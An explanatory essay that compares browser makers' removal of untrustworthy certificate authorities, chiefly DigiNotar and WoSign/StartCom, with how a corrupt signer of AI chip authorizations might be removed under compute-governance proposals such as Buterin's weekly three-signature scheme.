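# Removing an Untrustworthy Signer of AI Chip Authorizations: What the Distrust of Certificate Authorities Shows

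## What are certificate authorities and AI key holders, and why compare them?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates stating which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Browsers check these certificates every time they open a secure connection. Under some proposals for slowing dangerous AI development, large AI chips would run only while they kept receiving fresh chip authorizations (signed messages that expire). AI key holders, which do not exist yet, would be the few trusted bodies with the private keys needed to sign these authorizations.

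Certificate authorities (CAs) and AI key holders are both signers, bodies whose digital signatures other machines accept automatically. A signer can be hacked, give in to a government or lie, so any system that relies on signers needs a way to remove a bad one. Nobody has yet had to do this for AI chips, but browser makers have done it repeatedly, from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that intruders broke into in 2011, to the Indian CA eMudhra in October 2026. They call it distrust, which means that the browser stops accepting some or all of the CA's certificates.

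### Signatures that anyone can check

A signature scheme consists of three procedures. Key generation produces two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing uses the private key to produce a signature on a message. Verification uses the public key to determine whether a signature is valid for a given message. Cryptographers call a scheme secure if an attacker who knows the public key and can obtain signatures on messages of their choice cannot in practice produce a valid signature on a new message.

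RSA, one of the oldest schemes and still common, shows how this can work. The signer picks two large prime numbers p and q and publishes their product n along with a number e. The signer also chooses a secret number d so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a message, the signer first runs it through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces text of any length to a short fingerprint h. The signature is s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The verifier computes s^e mod n and checks that it equals h.

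As a small example, let p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33. If e = 3, then d = 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. A message with fingerprint 4 gets the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The verifier computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the fingerprint. Anyone can factor 33 and work out d, but in real use n has at least 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a number that size. Real signers also pad the fingerprint before signing it.

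Checking a signature requires no secret, so a billion phones can do it without storing anything that would help a thief forge one. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the private key, not who used it or whether the signed statement is true. A thief with a copy of the key can produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the owner's, and the owner, who still has the key, may not notice the theft.

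New doubts arose in the first days of December 2026 about how long RSA and its main rival, elliptic-curve signatures, will stay safe. Three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*. The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected, but Soghoian (2026) collected hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very widely used curve, was "broken", with the warning that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.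 Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. NIST (2026), the US standards body, also named no algorithm, but it told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to survive a future quantum computer) and said it remained confident in its own post-quantum standards.

This evidence is too thin to conclude that today's signatures can be forged, but it does point to a kind of failure that removing a bad signer cannot fix. Someone who can compute private keys from public ones can forge signatures without breaking into any signer's systems, and every signer using the same algorithm fails at once. Browsers can change algorithms through a software update, but an AI chip with the verification method fixed in its silicon would have to keep using that method for the years it stays in service.

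### One browser connection, step by step

When someone types bank.example into a browser, the server that answers sends a certificate, a short file containing the name bank.example, the site's public key, start and end dates, the issuer's name, and the issuer's signature over all of it. The browser then checks the chain of certificates that starts with this one.

1. It checks that the certificate really names bank.example and that today falls between the two dates.
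2. The server has also sent an intermediate certificate, which contains the public key that the CA uses for day-to-day business. With that key the browser verifies the signature on the site's certificate.
3. The intermediate certificate carries a signature of its own, which the CA made with its root key. The browser verifies this one with the public key in the CA's root certificate. It also checks that the intermediate certificate permits its holder to issue certificates, since otherwise the owner of any ordinary website could issue them for everybody else's.
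4. Nobody above the CA vouches for the root certificate. The browser looks for it in the root store, a list of root certificates that comes with the browser or the operating system. If the root is on the list, the chain holds. If it is missing, the user gets a warning page.
5. The server signs a record of the opening messages with the site's own private key, and the browser checks this against the public key in the certificate. An impostor who had merely copied the bank's certificate, which is public, would fail here.

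The whole process depends on step 4. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program, the team and policy that decide what goes into their root store, and a CA whose root they remove loses its trusted status whether it agrees or not. The intermediate certificate in step 2 exists mainly to limit the damage if a key leaks. It lets the CA keep the root key offline in a vault and use it only on rare, carefully witnessed occasions. If the everyday key leaks, the CA can cancel the intermediate certificate and make another without any browser having to change its list of roots.

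For the most common kind of certificate, the CA confirms only that the applicant controlled the domain name when the certificate was issued. To check this, the CA typically gives the applicant a random string to publish on the site or in the domain's address records. The CA doesn't vouch for the honesty of the business, so a fraudster who registers a domain name resembling the bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

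A thief with the CA's private key could skip the check and sign a certificate tying the bank's real name, bank.example, to the thief's own key. Every browser with that CA's root in its store would accept it. The thief would still have to get between the victim and the bank, for instance by controlling a wifi router, an internet provider or the system that translates names into network addresses. They could then pose as the bank, pass the traffic along to the real one and read all of it. The thief could not read recordings of earlier connections, because the CA never had the bank's private key.

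A CA's size makes almost no difference to the danger it poses. With few exceptions, any CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any name on the web, so a small CA that the bank has never heard of can do as much harm as the one the bank pays.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

The best-known proposal for several AI key holders acting together comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025) mostly argues for developing defensive technologies faster and keeping power dispersed. It also discusses slowing AI down, in response to a criticism Buterin found compelling: if superintelligent AI could be only a few years away, good defences may take too long to build, so dangerous work must be held back too.

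Buterin's first answer is legal liability for AI users, deployers and developers, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into. His second is the chip scheme, which he would support if he became convinced that liability rules were not "muscular" enough. The scheme would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He mentions simpler tools for this, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, before describing the cryptographic version.

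In that version, industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". All three bodies must sign, and at least one must have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware is exempt, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would create pressure against extending the scheme to laptops.

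The signatures would be the same for every device. For example, the three bodies might sign a message that says only "week 40", with no serial number, so that a signature that works for one machine works for all. Buterin wants this because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects any government that writes a safety rule to exempt its own military and the companies close to it. If the message names no device, a government can't use it to exempt particular ones.

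Without a further safeguard, though, this "all-or-nothing" property depends on the three bodies publishing each week's signatures or on somebody leaking them. If the bodies wanted to favour one data centre, they could pass the signatures privately to its operator, who would have every reason not to share them. In the same passage, Buterin suggests an optional check in which the chip also demands a zero-knowledge proof (a way of proving a fact without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everybody could copy them.

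Requiring all three signatures also reverses the web's problem. A single rogue CA can vouch for a false key, whereas a single rogue AI key holder could not keep even one chip running on its own, but could stop all of them by declining to sign. Someone who stole one key could supply the signature that its rightful owner was withholding, which would defeat a pause that only that owner had called.

Buterin concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He does not name the three bodies or say what should happen if one of them is corrupt, loses its key or ceases to exist. That is a large omission, given the unanimity rule and the weekly deadline. His more recent writing takes the same general direction. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, December 2026) describes him arguing for cryptographic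 checks and cross-border oversight, and against a plan in which one supposedly safe company gains a decisive lead and halts its rivals.

### Who would hold the keys in other designs

Most of the related designs have one signer, but some have none. For example, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes keeping records rather than granting permissions. Chips would regularly store fingerprints of the model in training, which inspectors could later use to check a developer's account of what it had done. Two reports from early 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips* from the think tank CNAS and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* from the research organisation RAND, discussed licences that a chip would have to renew. Both were written with US export controls in mind, for which the natural issuer is the chip maker or a single government.

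Such a scheme is usually called offline licensing. In Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a regulator holds the key, and a chip would stay disabled unless it had an unused licence from that regulator. Petrie argued that existing chips could get this through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, potentially within a year, if they already had three fairly common security features. The first is firmware verification, which makes the chip reject firmware from anyone but its maker. The second is rollback protection, which keeps the owner from reinstalling an older version that doesn't require a licence. The third is secure memory that survives a power cut, without which the chip could lose its record of used licences. Physical attacks remain possible, but they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably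 across thousands of chips.

If a chip accepts new firmware only with its manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer is already a signer and can rewrite the part of the firmware that checks licences. The manufacturer's key therefore matters more than the licensing key, whichever regulator or international body holds the latter.

A licence can also expire after a set amount of work rather than a set time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that acts as a temporary password and unlocks a fixed number of operations or memory transfers. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence from a "license provider", under the national rules or company policies that authorise the scheme. This suits export control, which aims to deny licences to stolen or smuggled chips while other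 chips keep working, but Buterin wants to rule out this kind of selective power.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts a central authority in charge of the same mechanism and calls the result a pause button. The authority would approve or refuse renewals according to current risk, legal status or compliance with safety rules, and licences could be sent over a network or on physical media. The paper identifies forged licences as a major risk and proposes secure key management to prevent them. That is a reasonable defence against thieves, but it offers no protection against the authority itself, which can issue valid licences without forging them.

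The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a broader idea that would put a secure enclosure around an AI chip and a processor that checks how the chip is being used. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers could update the checks as technology and policy change, and where a guarantee concerns future use, tampering should permanently disable the chip. The crucial power is therefore setting and changing the rules, and the literature leaves open who should hold it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, with no need for a single central authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the main report on the idea, sketches a path from voluntary best practice to legal requirement and then to international governance. If FlexHEG follows that path,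 the set of signers will have to change at least once, even if none of them ever misbehaves.

### What chips check for in late 2026

No known law requires an AI chip to hold a fresh signed permission, and no AI chip on the market is known to stop working without one. Some of the technology does exist. Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers unlock through a licence from Intel, though the processors still run if those functions stay locked.

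Congress is considering a law to check where advanced AI chips are. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of these chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clause. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism is loosely defined and includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, such as periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes the fair point that periodic audits give smugglers time to move things, and that nuclear inspectors come at random or on short notice for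 this reason.

By mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own people told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster is the only source for this, since they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment.

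The strictest option under the bill is a location signal from the chip. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip does the signing and someone else does the checking, which is the reverse of a chip authorization. A failed location check also produces only evidence, and the chip keeps working until someone acts on it. But to answer the challenge reliably, the chip needs a key its owner cannot extract and firmware its owner cannot replace, and a licensing scheme would need at least the same protection for firmware. If the bill passes and Commerce chooses the signal, some of the groundwork for chip authorizations will be in place.

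### Matching the parts

Buterin's essay does not mention certificate authorities, and it is unclear whether anyone else has compared them with AI key holders in print. The comparison is therefore best treated as an analogy, and each part of it needs testing.

The comparison is loose in places. A CA signs a separate certificate for each website, while Buterin's three bodies would sign a single message covering every machine in the world. Someone using a browser wants it to catch a false certificate, but the owner of a data centre during a pause may badly want the check not to work, and has physical access to the chips. The last row of the table has a gap on the AI side because the designs do not specify who could remove a signer from the list.

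| On the web | With AI chips | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | AI key holder | Signs statements that machines accept |
| Website certificate | Chip authorization | The signed statement, with an expiry date |
| Browser | Chip firmware | Checks the signature and acts on the result |
| Root store | The chip's list of accepted public keys | Determines whose signatures count |
| Website | Data centre | Needs the signature to operate normally |
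| Root program | Undecided | Adds signers to the list and removes them |

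## How was the DigiNotar break-in discovered, and what did removal take?

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and by 2011 belonged to the American company VASCO. The major browsers accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government relied on them for its websites and for traffic between its computers. That summer an intruder got DigiNotar's servers to sign certificates for sites whose owners had not requested them. Somebody then used one of these certificates to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

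Most of the public evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reports the firm's first findings, from less than a week's work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), published a year later, gives a much fuller account and corrects some of the early figures.

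### From the break-in to the attack

The intruder got in on 17 June through two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. The servers that signed certificates had no direct connection to the internet and stood in a room with a hand scanner, a PIN lock and a double set of doors, but they could be reached over the internal network. The intruder moved from machine to machine and reached them on 1 July. The signing servers all belonged to a single Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

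DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is built to prevent the keys from being extracted. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN, but DigiNotar left many keys active so that its servers could automatically sign routine lists of cancelled certificates. Anyone who controlled a server with an active key could get anything signed without extracting the key. The intruder's first attempts to create certificates, on 2 July, failed. On 10 July the intruder produced the first rogue certificate, for google.com and all its subdomains.

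DigiNotar had an automated daily check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, but the check had stopped working. When it resumed on 19 July, it showed a mismatch, and the company began revoking the rogue certificates (cancelling them before their expiry date). It revoked 128 at once, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. Meanwhile, staff found a message from the intruder in a script, brought in an outside security firm and learned that someone in Iran had been testing one of the certificates. By the end of July they believed they had contained the problem, and the company did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch government.

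The three batches add up to 332 certificates, but Fox-IT later found traces of 531 in the logs. One that DigiNotar had missed was for google.com. Someone tested it on 30 July from an address linked to the intruder, and mass use began on 4 August. The attackers most likely fed false addresses to the name servers of Iranian internet providers, which sent people to an imitation of Google's site. There they could collect passwords, read mail and copy the cookies that keep a user signed in. Fox-IT did not establish what they did with this information.

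The scale is known because many browsers check with the CA's server whether a certificate is still valid. By the evening of 29 August, DigiNotar's server had returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 different addresses. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. Prins put the Iranian share of the addresses above 99%. Hoogstraaten and colleagues gave a lower figure, 95% of the requests, and found that most of the rest came from proxies and similar relay services, which people in Iran may well have been using.

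These dates are the best evidence that DigiNotar's silence did more harm than the break-in itself. The company knew it had a problem on 19 July, 16 days before the mass interception began. Fox-IT found eight other suspicious serial numbers that somebody had checked with DigiNotar's server, but together they drew only 545 requests all summer. A warning in July would have given browser makers about two weeks to act before nearly all the known damage.

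Even if DigiNotar had reported the break-in in July, browser makers might not have done enough. When the CA Comodo immediately reported a similar break-in in March 2011, they blocked only the false certificates it told them about. The same response in July would have blocked the 332 false certificates that DigiNotar knew of but missed the one used in the attack. To stop the attack, browser makers would have had to remove the whole CA or insist on a much deeper investigation.

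### Why the alarm came from outside

In the last days of August, an Iranian Gmail user wrote on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser had blocked him with a certificate warning. (Fox-IT's final report dates the post to the 28th, but German officials apparently heard of it on the 27th.) The false certificate would have passed the usual checks because DigiNotar's own key had signed it. But Chrome also checked it against a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's own sites, a technique known as pinning, and DigiNotar's key was not on the list.

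The discovery was largely luck. The attackers had targeted users of Google, which also makes the Chrome browser, and one of the victims used Chrome and complained in public. The attackers had also made certificates for Yahoo, but pinning would not have protected users of Yahoo's mail. Replying to reader comments on Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla's Daniel Veditz agreed that pinning clearly worked but objected that hardcoding keys doesn't scale. Certificate Transparency, introduced later, lets any site owner search public logs for false certificates.

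The warning went from the forum to the German government's computer emergency team, and then to its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, at about 12:30 on 29 August, according to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis. Govcert called DigiNotar, which revoked the certificate that evening, 41 days after the company's own check had found the first rogue certificates.

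Audits didn't reveal the break-in either. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that every government body had relied on one outside audit firm. The firm examined the CA fully once every three years and checked parts of it in between, always with notice. Its latest report dated from March 2011. The telecoms regulator OPTA, which normally requested the report around August, hadn't yet done so. DigiNotar was also contractually required, through its work for the government, to report serious incidents, but it didn't report the break-in.

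An audit in March was too early to detect the June break-in, but it could have found the weaknesses that made the break-in easy. Fox-IT found unpatched web servers, no antivirus software on the machines it investigated and no secure central logging. These problems are unlikely to have all arisen since the spring. The security company F-Secure also found pages that hackers had planted on DigiNotar's website in 2009 and that were still online when the break-in became public.

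### Why DigiNotar could not just cancel the false certificates

To revoke a certificate, a CA needs its serial number. DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number. Serial numbers were in a separate database, and the intruder had deleted records from it. Fox-IT found serial numbers for 333 of the 531 rogue certificates. For the other 198, it had only a log entry for each. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

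The true number could have been higher than 531, because Fox-IT had recognised these certificates by their conspicuous names, such as those of the CIA, Skype and Facebook, and would have missed an ordinary-looking name. A clean log could not rule out further certificates either, since the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled. On the server that signed government certificates, somebody had switched logging off for eight hours on 2 July. The intruder could also have saved a copy of the database, signed more certificates and then restored the copy to remove the evidence.

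Fox-IT found a partial remedy. DigiNotar's server had followed the standard and returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, even one the company had no record of. From 1 September, it returned "revoked" for any number missing from the company's records. But some software, such as Internet Explorer 6, never queried the server. The signing software may also have been able to give a false certificate the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, and the server would still have returned "good" for that certificate. Because dates might be faked in this way, browsers could not safely keep accepting every certificate dated before the break-in.

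Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that software makers had to stop trusting all the CAs that DigiNotar ran on these servers, except one for card payments in shops. The intruder had reached that CA's server too, but could not have signed anything without an active key, and the smartcard that activated the key had reportedly been in a vault throughout. A key holder that authorizes AI chips by signing one message a week, as in Buterin's scheme, could keep its key offline in the same way, but this would be much harder for a licensing body that answers requests from individual chips all day.

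Mozilla gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently: it had failed to notify anyone, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, which had reported its break-in immediately and stayed in the root store. The same intruder may well have attacked both companies, because Fox-IT found a script at DigiNotar containing a boastful phrase that had also appeared after the Comodo attack. Comodo could also identify its false certificates, so the comparison doesn't show how much its honesty mattered on its own. But if DigiNotar had been removed just for being hacked, other CAs would have had a reason to hide their own break-ins.

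Removal took several attempts. Mozilla first deleted DigiNotar's root from its list. But other CAs had signed some of DigiNotar's certificates (called cross-signing), so a browser could still follow a chain from a DigiNotar certificate to another company's root. A second update on 6 September marked DigiNotar's root and several intermediate certificates as explicitly distrusted, according to a Mozilla security advisory (2011).

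Microsoft took similar steps. On 29 August it removed two DigiNotar roots from the list that Windows Vista and later versions used. Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat* explains that those systems checked for changes only every seven days, while Windows XP and Server 2003 had a fixed list and needed a patch. In early September Microsoft released an update that explicitly blocked DigiNotar's certificates. A week later, Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) announced another update to block six more DigiNotar certificates that Entrust and GTE had cross-signed.

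### How the Dutch state's dependence slowed removal

DigiNotar was one of seven companies that issued certificates under the Dutch state's root. Distrusting DigiNotar's own root did not affect these certificates, so browser makers had to decide separately whether to trust the ones DigiNotar had issued. Govcert told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them through an independent process and that the intruder had not compromised them. At the government's request, Mozilla exempted them in its first update.

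Govcert's assurance seems to have rested largely on DigiNotar's word. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the company said in a call on the morning of 30 August that the break-in had affected only its own-brand certificates. On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates, and the state withdrew its assurance. Mozilla then dropped the exemption. The intruder had held administrator rights on the government signing server since the night of 1 July. Nobody has proved that this server issued a rogue certificate, so the exemption may have done no harm. But Firefox had accepted the server's certificates for several more days because of a mistaken assurance from the government, which was DigiNotar's customer.

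That same Friday evening, a committee of senior officials proposed withdrawing trust in DigiNotar and taking over its operations. Ministers met at nine, and the government got VASCO's board to agree by telephone. During the night the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, told the press that he could not guarantee the security of government websites. By ten on Saturday morning the state was running DigiNotar's certificate business, while its lawyers were still arranging the power of attorney. Dirkx calls this a legal leap in the dark but judges it right in hindsight.

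Officials took control of DigiNotar to keep it running long enough for customers to move to other CAs. They also feared that without the takeover, browser makers would distrust every certificate under the state's root, including those from the six companies that had done nothing wrong.

Moving customers was slow because the government didn't know how many DigiNotar certificates each of its bodies held or what they used them for. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to the trade magazine CIO. Donner expected to replace the ones on websites within days, but replacing those on computers that exchanged data automatically was harder. At the vehicle registry, for example, every connected organisation, including the police and insurers, had to switch at the same moment or the exchange would collapse.

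Microsoft was meanwhile preparing an update that would block every site using a DigiNotar certificate. Dutch officials worried that it could interrupt ordinary payments and asked for more time. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, confirmed that Microsoft would hold the update back in the Netherlands for one week, at the government's "explicit request". The government had publicly withdrawn its own trust in the same certificates two days earlier. Dutch users could install the update by hand, but those who didn't went without the protection that Microsoft was sending to the rest of the world.

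The delay seems to have achieved its aim. There were some disruptions between the vehicle registry and local governments, but Schiphol airport, the railways and financial transactions were unaffected. But according to press reports collected in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the government in effect told citizens to go back to pen and paper for official business. The state was also lucky that the bad news came on a Friday, which left a weekend to prepare, and that many of the officials involved had recently taken part in a cyber-crisis exercise.

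Government bodies also disagreed about how to proceed. The interior ministry wanted an orderly migration, but on 14 September OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding electronic signatures. DigiNotar then had to revoke all its certificates for such signatures, and some of the affected parties, including other government organisations, took OPTA to court.

On 30 August VASCO said it expected the effect on DigiNotar's web certificate business to be "minimal". DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day, 22 days after the false Google certificate became public. Some of its certificates remained valid after the bankruptcy, the last government ones until 28 September and most of the rest until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its DigiNotar certificates even after that, having added other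 safeguards and accepted the remaining risk.

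## How were WoSign and StartCom caught breaking the rules on purpose?

The head of WoSign, a Chinese CA, approved forbidden certificates himself, whereas an intruder made DigiNotar's false ones. WoSign had also secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, which then broke the same rule. Browser makers and volunteers worked this out in 2016, mostly from public records, while both companies denied it.

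### The GitHub certificate

The investigation began with an older mistake by WoSign. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger was applying for a certificate for med.ucf.edu, one part of a university's website, and accidentally asked for www.ucf.edu as well. WoSign approved the request without checking that he controlled that address. He then used his personal page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to confirm the fault, and WoSign gave him a certificate for github.com itself.

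*CA/WoSign Issues*, Mozilla's list of the company's known and suspected failures, attributes the GitHub certificate to a bug that let an applicant who had proved control of one domain add any other domain to the order. WoSign noticed the certificate the next day because "github" was on its list of high-value names, and revoked it. But it didn't look for other cases, and it fixed the bug two months later only as part of an unrelated update. It eventually counted 33 certificates wrongly issued through this bug and a related one.

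WoSign did not report any of this to Mozilla, although Mozilla's policy required it to. GitHub's security team alerted Google on 17 August 2016, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). A week later Gervase Markham, Mozilla's lead investigator, opened a public discussion. In *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*, Markham (2016) noted that the university's certificate had still not been revoked after 14 months. He also described a certificate that WoSign had issued in the summer of 2016 but dated December 2015.

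### Why a CA would write a false date

The false date got around a ban on SHA-1, an old hash function. SHA-1 was becoming too weak to stop an attacker from making two certificates with the same fingerprint. An attacker who can do this can get a CA to sign the harmless certificate and then move the signature to the other. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets minimum rules called the Baseline Requirements. From 1 January 2016, these rules prohibited CAs from issuing new certificates with SHA-1.

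Websites could keep using the SHA-1 certificates they already had, so browsers used the start date in each certificate to tell old ones from new ones. But the CA fills in that date, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the time of signing. A CA could sign a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

Some customers badly wanted SHA-1 certificates because their payment terminals or old Windows computers could not handle the replacement, SHA-256. They could get one honestly by asking for an exception, as the payment company WorldPay did in February 2016. It asked the Forum for eight certificates, and after a public discussion the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was at the meeting where members discussed the request, so he almost certainly knew how seriously they took the ban.

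### One certificate with two dates

WoSign's certificate for my.xbniao.com had a start date of 20 December 2015, 07:48:31 GMT, which WoSign could choose freely. The certificate also contained a receipt from a Certificate Transparency log, timestamped 18 January 2016, 05:33:21 GMT. The log's operator signs a receipt for each certificate submitted, using its own key, so WoSign could not forge one. A CA has to get the receipt before signing the final certificate that contains it, so WoSign cannot have signed this certificate before 18 January, almost 29 days after the start date and well after the ban began.

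WoSign had included this evidence because the certificate was of a premium type, for which the CA checks the customer's legal identity, and Chrome gave such certificates special treatment only if they contained log receipts. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the main investigation report, identified six premium certificates with gaps of at least 10 days. Three of them had receipts from 31 December, just before the ban. None of the other premium certificates with receipts, out of the 898 that WoSign had issued, had a gap of more than 51 hours.

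Most of the suspect certificates had no receipt, so the case against them was circumstantial. Sixty-two SHA-1 certificates were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday in China. WoSign's staff normally approved certificates of this type by hand on working days, and the times on those certificates showed a lunch break. The times on the 62 were scattered over all 24 hours.

Two of the 62 were test certificates that outsiders had obtained. Researchers at the security firm Computest had found that changing one value in a request to StartCom's automated service produced a certificate signed by WoSign. Wilson (2016), in *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*, records that WoSign issued these certificates on 23 and 28 June 2016 but dated both 20 December 2015. Wang explained that WoSign had stopped using the code on that December date, which did not explain why the code was still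 signing certificates six months later.

The case of Tyro, an Australian payments company, came closest to showing intent. Its SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and its usual supplier had issued a SHA-256 replacement. Readers of Markham's *WoSign and StartCom* (2016), the public thread about the findings, found a notice warning shops that tills on older versions of Windows XP could not accept the new certificate. On 8 June, a SHA-1 certificate issued to Tyro by StartCom appeared in the public logs. It was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. If that date were true, Tyro would have bought from an unfamiliar supplier six months early and left the certificate unused until the old one expired.

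In a report of 16 September, WoSign (2016) conceded only 8 of 64 suspect certificates and blamed bugs for all of them. The report quoted an email from Wang telling staff to issue no SHA-1 certificates after 30 December 2015, "NO EXCEPTION!" The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, recorded that three weeks later the company admitted to backdating 64 certificates. Bugs did cause some of these, but they did so by triggering a route that WoSign had created for backdating and had also used deliberately. Wang had approved the Tyro certificates.

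Nobody is known to have used the 64 certificates to intercept traffic, so they did far less direct harm than DigiNotar's. They mattered because WoSign had evaded a security rule and then denied it when asked.

### The hidden purchase of StartCom

Mozilla requires CAs to report changes of ownership, because its decision to trust a CA depends partly on who is in charge. Markham (2016), in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, used company registers to show that WoSign had broken this rule too. In August 2015 someone set up two companies called StartCom CA Ltd, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain. Around 1 November, the 15 shareholders of StartCom's Israeli company transferred all their shares to the British company. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one. Wang became sole director of the Israeli company.

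The purchase was legal and the records were public, but both CAs denied that there was anything to report. In February 2016, Wang told Mozilla that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. When a former StartCom employee tried to draw attention to the purchase, the company threatened legal action. Even after Markham published the ownership chain, Wang replied that the transaction was not finished.

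StartCom's certificates also showed the change. In late December 2015 it adopted serial numbers that, like WoSign's, always began with a digit from 1 to 6 when written in hexadecimal (base 16). The days when it issued the fewest certificates moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. While its website was closed for the upgrade, StartCom issued three certificates for Wang's personal blog. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using WoSign's systems or a copy of them, and that it was reasonable to treat the two companies alike.

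After the purchase, both companies voted on seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, which allows only one vote per corporate group, though their votes never decided the result. Hidden control could do more damage among AI key holders. Buterin's rule that three bodies must all sign protects against one corrupt body only if the three are independent. If one secretly controlled the other two, it could authorize chips on its own. Company registers exposed WoSign, but they would be little help if a government were quietly directing an international body.

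### What the browser makers did

WoSign offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, arguing that its users in China deserved the same protection as everyone else. Mozilla announced its decision on 24 October in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). From version 51, Firefox would reject any certificate from the two CAs with a start date after 21 October 2016. It would still accept older ones, except known backdated ones, which Mozilla blocked individually. The new check identified the CAs' roots by name so that it would also cover chains running through another CA's cross-signature. Such cross-signatures had complicated the removal of DigiNotar.

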